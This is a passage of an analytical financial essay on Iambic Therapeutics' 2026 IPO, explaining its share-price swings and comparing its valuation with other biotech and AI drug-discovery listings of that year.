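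The buy ratings are therefore almost no evidence of demand. The gap between the price targets is more informative. Two banks that had read Iambic's documents closely and had reason to be favourable set targets $8 a share apart, a difference of about $380 million for the whole company, or half its value at the IPO. Wall Street Zen, a research site that had no part in the sale, raised its rating only to "hold" on 7 November.

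Investors didn't react much to the ratings either. Jones reports that the shares rose 4.1% that Monday, while the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology, rose 3.2%.

Third-quarter results could reveal little about the IPO, because the quarter ended two weeks before it. City Therapeutics (2026), which had begun trading on the same day as Iambic, published its results on 23 November and said its cash should last into 2029. US rules gave Iambic until 30 November to file its first quarterly report. The most useful figure in that report is the cash Iambic held on 30 September. It shows how much private funding was left, which removes the main uncertainty about what IPO investors paid for the company apart from its cash.

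The FDA's deadline for objecting to trials of IAM217, the KIF18A drug, also passed during these weeks, around 4 November. Iambic had set aside far less money for that drug than for IAM1363, so the FDA's decision is very unlikely to explain why the company lost more than a third of its value.

### How much of the fall came from the market

Technology shares fell in the same period. The Nasdaq 100 dropped 7%, from 29,946.60 in mid-October, according to 24/7 Wall St., to 27,850.47 on 9 November, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Iambic Therapeutics Incorporation Aktie (IAM)*. The same percentage drop would have taken Iambic's shares from $24.50 to about $22.80. Shares in young biotechs tend to move more than the index, but even a fall three times as large would have left Iambic's above $19.

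The index holds few companies like Iambic, so the other new biotech shares are a better comparison. Five of the seven that listed in October were down, which suggests that investors had become less interested in new biotech issues generally. But City was up about 2% over the same weeks, and Lycia, which listed a week later, was up 70%. A poor market probably explains why Iambic was a little below $16 rather than a little above it, but not why the shares had earlier traded at $24.50.

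### Why the shares jumped

The banks could have caused part of the jump by underpricing the shares. At the usual discount of 10% to 15%, a $16 offer implies that Iambic's banks expected a market price of about $17.80 to $18.80. A discount rewards funds for honest orders. It also keeps less informed investors in the market, as the economist Kevin Rock argued in 1986. These investors get all the shares they ask for when better informed investors stay away, but only a few when both groups want them. They end up with too much of the bad IPOs, and they'll stop buying unless new shares are cheap on average.

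If the shares rose only because the banks had priced them below their real worth, the gain should have lasted. Shares worth $18.30 in mid-October would have been worth about $17 after a 7% fall in the market. The actual price of $15.39 isn't far below that for such a volatile share, so the banks may have priced the shares at a modest discount. But a discount of that size would explain only about a quarter of the rise to $24.50.

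Another possibility is unmet demand. Funds that receive fewer shares than they ordered may buy the rest on the market, which pushes the price up for a few days. The price should then hold fairly steady, because these funds want to keep what they buy.

Unfilled orders in an IPO don't always lead to a large rise when trading begins. Investors ordered more than ten times the shares available in the 2026 IPO of Seaport Therapeutics, another biotech, yet the shares rose only 17% in their debut, Quartz (2026) reported. Some of those orders were probably inflated, and Seaport had already absorbed some of the demand by selling 20% more shares than planned and pricing them at the top of its range. Iambic did neither, so it may have left more real demand unmet even though it received far fewer orders.

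Unmet demand is a good explanation for the first two days of trading but a poor one for the next three weeks. Funds that were willing to pay $24 for Iambic in October should have been eager to buy at $16 or less, and enough such funds would have stopped the fall. Either few funds had been willing to pay that much, or they quickly changed their minds.

Enthusiasm among small investors predicts the reversal much better. These investors rarely receive shares in a US biotech IPO, so most have to wait for the first day of trading. They would have seen that Iambic had AI in its pitch and Nvidia among its backers, but few could have assessed a HER2 inhibitor. In 2006, Cornelli, Goldreich and Alexander Ljungqvist found evidence of this pattern in European IPOs whose shares small investors could trade informally before the listing. Where those investors had paid high prices, the shares tended to start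 high on the exchange and then fall back over the following year.

Iambic's shares did fall back, and much faster. But a price chart can't show who was buying, and professional traders hoping for a quick profit would have produced the same price pattern. Brokers' records of small orders in the first two days would be much better evidence of who was buying.

### How few shares could trade

The fourth explanation is that very few shares were for sale. Iambic sold about 20% of the company, and lock-up agreements kept most of the rest off the market. Some of the IPO shares also went to people who were unlikely to sell them. Rachlin, the director who reported buying 718,750 shares, paid $16 each on 16 October, when the market price was about $24.50, so he must have bought them in the IPO. Directors are normally subject to the lock-up.

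| Shares likely to trade | Number | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Everything sold in the IPO | 9.4 million | 20% |
| Without ARK and Duquesne, if they took their full 40% | 5.6 million | 12% |
| Without Rachlin as well | 4.9 million | 10% |

The over-allotment option could have added up to 1.4 million shares to each row. ARK and Duquesne may have been free to sell the shares they bought, but they were less likely than most investors to sell in the first week because they were existing shareholders who had asked for more.

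If a fund had ordered 500,000 shares and received 100,000, it would have needed to buy 8% of the 4.9 million shares in the last row to get the rest. A dozen such funds would have needed nearly all of them. The owners of those shares would have sold only at a much higher price. When the price rose from $16 to $24.50, the 4.9 million shares gained about $42 million in value, while the company's calculated value rose by about $400 million.

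Scarcity also makes it harder for sceptics to bet against a share. They can borrow it, sell it and hope to buy it back for less, but only if someone has shares to lend. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when investors disagree and few can bet against a share, the optimists set the price. As early buyers take their profits and more shares become available to borrow, the price should fall. A small float makes the fall steeper, since a few large sellers can overwhelm the buyers. Iambic's slide from $25 to $9.60 and its partial recovery fit this pattern better than they fit a gradual change of opinion about its drugs.

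A small float isn't enough by itself to explain the jump, though. Parabilis, whose $670 million IPO in June was the largest on record for a biotech, rose 58% on its first day to a market value of about $3.7 billion, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). Those figures imply it sold about 29% of the company. Seaport sold about 27% by the same calculation and rose less than a third as much. Parabilis had also increased its price and the number of shares before it listed, so far more stock was available to its buyers than to Iambic's. The size of the float mostly affects how far a given amount of demand moves the price.

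For Iambic, the most likely explanation is that the banks priced the shares at a modest discount and eager buyers, including some hoping to resell quickly, competed for perhaps five million shares. $24.50 is therefore a poor measure of what the market as a whole thought Iambic was worth. The price of $15.39 is better evidence because early buyers had had more than three weeks to sell by then, although the float was still small.

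If the underwriters had not yet used their option when the price dropped below $16, they could have softened the fall by buying 1.4 million shares on the market, equal to more than a quarter of the 4.9 million. The drop to $9.60 suggests that this support was absent or too weak. One plausible reason is that they had already exercised the option while the shares were near $24, as Ambiq's underwriters did within days of its listing. They would then have had no shares left to buy back when the price fell.

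Most of the earlier shareholders' 38 million shares can be sold once the lock-up ends in about April 2027. That total is nearly eight times the 4.9 million shares that probably made up most of the early trading, so the end of the lock-up will be another test of whether scarcity is holding up the price. If it still is, the shares should fall by more than the slight dip that is usual when a lock-up ends.

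## Iambic beside the other biotech IPOs of 2026

Babu's *Milestone Monday* (2026) counted 26 drug developers that had gone public in the US that year by 19 October, raising $8.19 billion in total. The average was about $315 million, more than twice Iambic's $150 million. But the deals were getting smaller. BioCentury's *Four biotechs raise over $1.2B in strong IPO run* (2026) counted 20 IPOs worth $6.9 billion by early August, an average of $345 million. If the two tallies cover the same kinds of company, the next six IPOs averaged about $215 million. The seven drug developers that listed in October averaged $163 million, and Iambic's IPO was the median.

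Buyers had also become less confident. In August, 16 of the year's 20 new biotechs were trading at least 20% above their debut price, and the SPDR S&P Biotech ETF had nearly doubled in a year, BioPharma Dive (2026) reported. ADARx Pharmaceuticals, which raised $446 million in late September, was still above its offer price on 1 October, according to Capsul News' *Milestone Monday* (2026). By early November it was 20% below its offer price, and Electra Therapeutics, which had listed a week before ADARx, was 45% below its own, according to Renaissance Capital's *Recently Priced IPOs*. Iambic filed its prospectus in September, when buyers were still confident, and sold its shares as their confidence was falling.

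Other industries had a worse year for IPOs than biotech. Across all industries, 121 companies had gone public in the US by 10 November, 36% fewer than a year earlier, according to Institutional Investor.

### Which companies raised the most

Investors mostly wanted companies with well-advanced drugs. All but one of the biotechs that listed in the first quarter had a drug in mid- or late-stage trials, and no company without a drug in trials had gone public since 2024, according to a separate review by BioPharma Dive (2026). The first-quarter exception was probably Aktis Oncology, which raised $318 million in January with its lead cancer drug in Phase 1b. So a company at Iambic's stage could raise a large sum, but few had tried.

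Odyssey Therapeutics shows how much a company's stage of drug development can matter. It filed for an IPO in January 2025, when it had no drug in trials, and gave up in June. In May 2026 it tried again with a drug for ulcerative colitis heading into Phase 2, and raised $279 million, more than it had sought, BioSpace reported. The market had also improved, so the drug's progress doesn't fully explain the different result.

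The table compares Iambic with five of the year's other listings. The values count only shares already issued, except for Veradermics, whose figure probably includes options.

| Company and month | Raised | Price against the range | Value at the offer price | Lead drug | First-day return | Later return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veradermics, February | $256 million | Above | $612 million | Hair loss, Phase 3 | +122% | About +600% (1 October) |
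| Eikon, February | $381 million | Top | $908 million | Melanoma, Phase 2/3 | −17% | Below offer price (March) |
| Generate, February | $400 million | Midpoint | $2 billion | Asthma, Phase 3 | −21% | +6% (late summer) |
| Parabilis, June | $670 million | Above | About $2.3 billion | Desmoid tumours, Phase 3 planned | +58% | – |
| BlossomHill, August | $150 million | Midpoint | $490 million | Lung cancer, Phase 1/2 | 0% | 0% (late August) |
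| Iambic, October | $150 million | Midpoint | $758 million | HER2 cancers, Phase 1 | At most +56% | −4% (9 November) |

Parabilis's total rose to $770.5 million after its underwriters used their over-allotment option in full, according to Van Arnum (2026) in *Biotech IPOs*. Parabilis took the year's record from Kailera Therapeutics, which had raised $625 million in April for an obesity drug in Phase 3.

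In early February, investors seemed to prefer familiar drugs. Veradermics is developing a better version of minoxidil, an old hair-loss treatment, and SpyGlass Pharma has an implant that slowly releases an existing glaucoma drug. Shares in both companies rose sharply. Eikon and the Belgian company AgomAb listed in the same week, and their shares fell. BioCentury's *Eikon, Agomab raise $350M total in IPOs, sink in aftermarket* (2026) noted that these two had the more innovative products.

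That preference didn't last, or was never very strong. Parabilis uses its own platform to make peptides (short chains of amino acids) that can reach targets inside cells that other drugs can't, and demand was high enough for it to raise both the price and the size of its offering. The difference from Eikon may be that Parabilis's platform had already produced a drug that shrank tumours in patients.

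### The AI companies

The US listing most like Iambic's is that of Generate:Biomedicines. Its models design proteins, including antibodies, while Iambic's design small molecules. Generate's lead drug, GB-0895, is an antibody that blocks TSLP, a protein that helps set off inflammation in the airways. Amgen already sells Tezspire, an asthma antibody against TSLP. So Generate, like Iambic, has chosen a proven target and must show that its molecule is better.

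Generate hopes its drug's advantage will be convenience, with two injections a year instead of one a month. Two Phase 3 trials with about 1,600 patients in total began in December 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *Generate's IPO gets over the line, raising $400m* (2026). GSK already has approval for a twice-yearly asthma antibody that works differently, so twice-yearly dosing won't be unique to Generate.

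AI is central to how Generate finds drugs. Renaissance Capital's *Asthma-focused AI biotech Generate Biomedicines prices IPO at $16 midpoint* (2026) reports that Generate had taken three computer-engineered proteins into human trials, and the company has alliances with Novartis and Amgen. But about $300 million of the $400 million it raised was for testing one asthma drug, so its investors were mostly betting on that drug's trials, much as Iambic's were on IAM1363.

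Generate sold 25 million shares at $16, the midpoint of a $15 to $17 range. Bloomberg Law's *Flagship-Backed Generate Biomedicines Raises $400 Million in IPO* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the IPO was oversubscribed. The shares closed their first day at $12.65, leaving IPO buyers with a paper loss of $84 million.

Generate's shares later recovered to $20.86, 30% above the offer price, sometime after the company's second-quarter results, then fell back to $16.97, according to Stock Analysis' *Generate Biomedicines, Inc. (GENB)*. The fall apparently followed new data on GB-0895. Investors could have changed their view of Generate's software over those months, but the rise in biotech shares and the news about the drug are simpler explanations for most of the movement.

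Eikon Therapeutics belongs in this group only loosely. Its original platform uses microscopes to track single proteins inside living cells and software to analyse the images. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* called the platform "relatively unproven" and attributed Eikon's appeal mainly to its chief executive, Roger Perlmutter, and his team's earlier successes at Merck. Eikon had licensed its lead cancer drug from another company. Its IPO is therefore weak evidence of how investors view AI drug discovery, though it bears on whether they will pay for an unproven discovery method.

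Eikon sold 20% more shares in its IPO than planned, at the top of its price range. A banker told IFR that orders came to several times the shares available and included one for $30 million from Merck (*Eikon prices upsized US$381m IPO with Merck as anchor investor*). The shares still fell 17% on the first day.

Eikon's earlier investors had already taken a much larger loss. Axios (2026) reported that the company was worth $908 million at the offer price, down from $1.85 billion in 2025. Investors in the February 2025 round had paid the equivalent of $43.55 a share, and a year later the public paid $18, or 59% less. Iambic's most recent private investors roughly broke even at the offer price, so its IPO was a clear success by this standard.

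Investors ordered more shares than were on offer in both the Generate and Eikon IPOs, but both stocks fell afterwards. Iambic's stock jumped after an IPO on unremarkable terms. Orders were a poor guide to later performance in these cases, possibly because investors ordered more shares than they wanted.

Insilico Medicine, another AI drug company and the developer of the lung drug rentosertib, listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025. It raised about HK$2.28 billion ($293 million), with Eli Lilly and Tencent among the cornerstone investors, and the shares closed their first day about 25% higher. Small investors, who can apply for shares directly in a Hong Kong IPO, asked for more than 1,400 times the number first set aside for them. That is strong evidence of interest in an AI drug company, but many Hong Kong IPOs that year drew huge orders from small investors, who often borrow to apply and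 sell within days.

### BlossomHill: the same deal at a lower valuation

BlossomHill Therapeutics is the closest comparison to Iambic. Both are San Diego companies developing small-molecule cancer drugs, and BlossomHill's IPO on 6 August matched Iambic's in size, price and price range. J.P. Morgan was a bookrunner for both. Yet buyers valued BlossomHill at $490 million and Iambic at $758 million, so BlossomHill had to sell 31% of the company to raise $150 million, while Iambic sold only 20%.

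**The lead drug** doesn't explain the difference. BlossomHill's drug blocks EGFR, the growth protein that drives many lung cancers, and should work against tumours resistant to AstraZeneca's Tagrisso. One form of this resistance develops in 13% of patients who take Tagrisso or similar drugs, and early Phase 1 results suggest that BlossomHill's drug can overcome it, according to Renaissance Capital. The company planned to begin a Phase 2 trial in the first quarter of 2027 that could support accelerated approval. Iambic hoped to start its own registrational trial that year, so BlossomHill was at least level and possibly slightly ahead.

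BlossomHill also had a second drug in trials, for blood cancer, while Iambic's second drug was still waiting for permission to start trials. BlossomHill's founders had built Turning Point Therapeutics, which Bristol Myers Squibb bought for about $4 billion. An investor judging only by drugs and track record could reasonably have expected BlossomHill to be worth more than Iambic.

Cash probably explains part of the gap. If Iambic had $50 million to $100 million more left from its private rounds than BlossomHill did, that would account for 19% to 37% of the gap.

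**Partnerships** could explain another part of the gap. Under generous assumptions, insitro's deal with AstraZeneca was worth about $64 million, counting the upfront payment and a 5% chance of receiving the rest. If Iambic's agreements with Takeda and AbbVie were each worth that much, they would add $128 million, nearly half the gap. This is probably too high, because Iambic would have already spent some of the upfront money or included it in its cash.

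If the two companies' drugs were equally valuable, that leaves between about $40 million and the full $268 million for everything else, including the AI. If BlossomHill's drugs were worth more, the premium for Iambic's software could be larger. Separating the partnerships from the AI is also somewhat artificial. AbbVie and Takeda signed up to use Iambic's technology, so an investor who paid for those partnerships was indirectly paying for the AI.

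**Past funding** is a less flattering explanation. Owners who have put a lot of money into a company resist an IPO price that would show a loss on their investment, and banks know this when they propose a price range. BlossomHill had raised about $173 million by early 2024, much less than Iambic's total. The next table shows each company's pre-money value divided by its private funding. The results are rough, and BlossomHill's is a maximum because its funding figure leaves out any later rounds.

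| Company | Private funding | Pre-money value at the IPO | Value per dollar of private funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | About $700 million | $1.6 billion | $2.30 |
| BlossomHill | At least $173 million | $340 million | At most $2.00 |
| Parabilis | Almost $1 billion | About $1.6 billion | $1.60 |
| Iambic | $462 million | $608 million | $1.30 |
| Eikon | $1.1 billion | $527 million | $0.50 |

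IPO investors valued Iambic more highly than BlossomHill, but possibly less highly relative to the money each company had raised before its IPO. The two ratios would be equal if BlossomHill had raised about $85 million more since early 2024. Investors didn't consistently reward AI among the other companies either, with Generate at the top of the table and Eikon at the bottom.

Iambic had used its funding to build an automated laboratory and large models, and to run a sizeable cancer trial. Some of the $268 million may reflect that it had bought more with its investors' money, although Eikon's result shows that past spending doesn't make a company valuable.

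The timing of the two IPOs makes Iambic's higher value more impressive. BlossomHill sold its shares in one of the best weeks of the year for biotech IPOs, alongside Braveheart Bio, which rose 66% on its first day. Demand was strong enough for BlossomHill to increase its offering from 7.8 million shares to 9.4 million, but its shares ended the first day where they started. In late August they were still at $16.00, according to an earlier edition of Renaissance Capital's *Recently Priced IPOs*. Investors seem to have agreed that $490 million was about right. Iambic was worth $729 million on 9 November, after a much rougher few weeks, so most of the gap in value remained.

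SpyGlass is another reason to be cautious about attributing Iambic's valuation to AI. It also raised $150 million at the midpoint of its range, and its product was in Phase 3, but it was valued at only $549 million. AgomAb, with drugs in Phase 2, was valued at $875 million. Valuations in 2026 varied so much with the size of a drug's potential market and investors' opinion of the science that Iambic's $758 million would not look unusual for a cancer company that never mentioned AI.

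### City and the other October listings

City Therapeutics develops drugs based on RNA interference, which stops cells from making a particular protein. It began trading on the same day as Iambic, so the two faced the same market conditions. The table compares the share prices of October's seven biotech IPOs in the first week of November with their offer prices.

| Company | Raised | Offer price | Return from the offer price |
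|---|---|---|---|
| Lycia Therapeutics | $318 million | $18 | +69% |
| Bambusa Therapeutics | $169 million | $16 | +6% |
| Retension Pharmaceuticals | $45 million | $12 | +4% |
| City Therapeutics | $200 million | $18 | +3% |
| TRex Bio | $117 million | $14 | −4% |
| Iambic | $150 million | $16 | −17% |
| Aspen Neuroscience | $141 million | $15 | −17% |

Four of the seven stocks were above their offer price, so the market for new biotech shares had weakened but not collapsed. Iambic ranked near the bottom of the group even after gaining 31% that day. It had closed at $10.17 the day before, which confirms that its earlier low of $9.60 was not an isolated trade.

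The comparison with City depends heavily on the date. Iambic was 20 percentage points behind in this table, but only about six points behind a few days later, because its shares had risen to $15.39 while City's had barely moved. City sold about 11.1 million shares, not many more than Iambic's 9.4 million, so a small float alone doesn't explain why Iambic's price swung so widely, unless far more of Iambic's shares went to holders who wouldn't sell.

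The AI label may have added to the swings. On 30 October, US technology shares fell 4.9% and Intel fell 29%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bambusa Therapeutics raises $168.9 million in biotech IPO priced at $16* (2026). Iambic's $10.17 close came on that day or within the following week. If many of Iambic's holders had bought it as an AI stock, they might well have sold it along with their other AI stocks. City's holders would not have had that reason to sell. Daily prices for both companies would test this better than two or three scattered prices.

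Lycia's IPO shows that investors in October would still pay high prices for some biotechs. The company is developing drugs that destroy disease-causing proteins outside cells, mainly for autoimmune and allergic diseases. Like Iambic, it has a new technology and early-stage drugs, so its success suggests that investors were still willing to pay for platforms when Iambic listed.

### How large an AI effect would have to be

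Three US listings are too few to measure how the AI label affected first-day returns. Nine other biotechs that listed between February and August rose by an average of 39% on their first day, but the results ranged from AgomAb's 8% loss to Veradermics's 122% gain, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. With that much variation, the average for three AI companies would have to differ from that of the nine by about 60 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Generate, Eikon and Iambic did worse on average by at least 33 points, and probably by less than 55. A gap of that size could mean that investors strongly disliked AI companies or that the label had no effect.

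More listings would help the comparison only if they were similar. Generate and Eikon sold their shares in February, before the summer rally, while Iambic sold its shares as the rally was ending. The three companies' drugs were also at different stages of development, and AI played little part in creating Eikon's.

Although there were only a few deals, US investors were evidently willing to fund an AI drug company with only Phase 1 results, so the losses at Recursion and Exscientia hadn't closed the market. Buyers of Generate's shares lost 21% in one day despite the company's AI platform and a full order book. Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told investors in February that platform companies were "testing how far investor appetite can extend". Three listings later, that appetite still varied from company to company.

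### Private money

Private investors have been far more generous. Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind offshoot, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, which is 14 times what Iambic raised in its IPO and about a quarter of what all 26 US biotech IPOs had raised by mid-October. If Dogum's figure of $5 billion for the year is right, more followed. Isomorphic had already raised $600 million in 2025 (Xtalks, 2026), when it had no drug in trials. A company without a drug in trials would have struggled to go public in the US.

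Isomorphic isn't typical, though. Its parent company is Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, a founder, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. Venture investors put $33.8 billion into biopharma companies in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by BioSpace, and most of it went to companies with later-stage drugs. Private investors therefore generally prefer such companies, much as public investors do, but a few are willing to invest very large sums in AI.

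In a private round, one enthusiastic lead investor can set the price, and anyone who thinks it is too high stays out. On an exchange, doubters can sell the shares and sometimes bet against them, so their opinion also affects the price. When investors disagree widely about a technology, as they do about AI drug discovery, the private price will tend to be higher even if the average opinion is the same in both markets.

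Private prices also go out of date. Eikon's price of $43.55 stood for a year because nobody had to trade at a new one until the IPO. A listed company is revalued every trading day, even when investors are panicking about something unrelated to it.

Public investors also give up less by waiting than venture funds do. A fund manager who isn't sure about IAM1363 can wait for the next trial results and buy the shares that afternoon. The price will have moved, but the manager will have avoided the risk of the trial failing. A venture fund that turns down Isomorphic may never be offered shares again, so it has more reason to invest before it can check the company's claims.

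Some private backers want more than a return on their shares. Nvidia, which invested in Iambic, sells the chips that AI drug discovery companies use to train their models. A drug company that invests may want an early look at the research. Either can benefit from an investment even if the shares lose money, so it will accept a higher price than a pension fund would.

Private investors can also negotiate to see unpublished data, and the largest often get a seat on the board. This should make their valuations more accurate, though not necessarily higher, since inspection sometimes reveals problems. Investors who can only read the prospectus have to allow for the software being worse than it sounds, and will usually pay less for it than for a drug with published results.

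The two groups overlap considerably. ARK and Duquesne owned Iambic shares before they offered to buy more in the IPO. At least five hedge funds had invested in Lycia before it listed, according to Institutional Investor, and one of them, Redmile, held 11.1%. A fund that pays one price privately and another on the exchange may have changed its mind about AI, but the difference could also reflect the shares' different rights, how much easier listed shares are to sell, or the months that may have passed between the two purchases.
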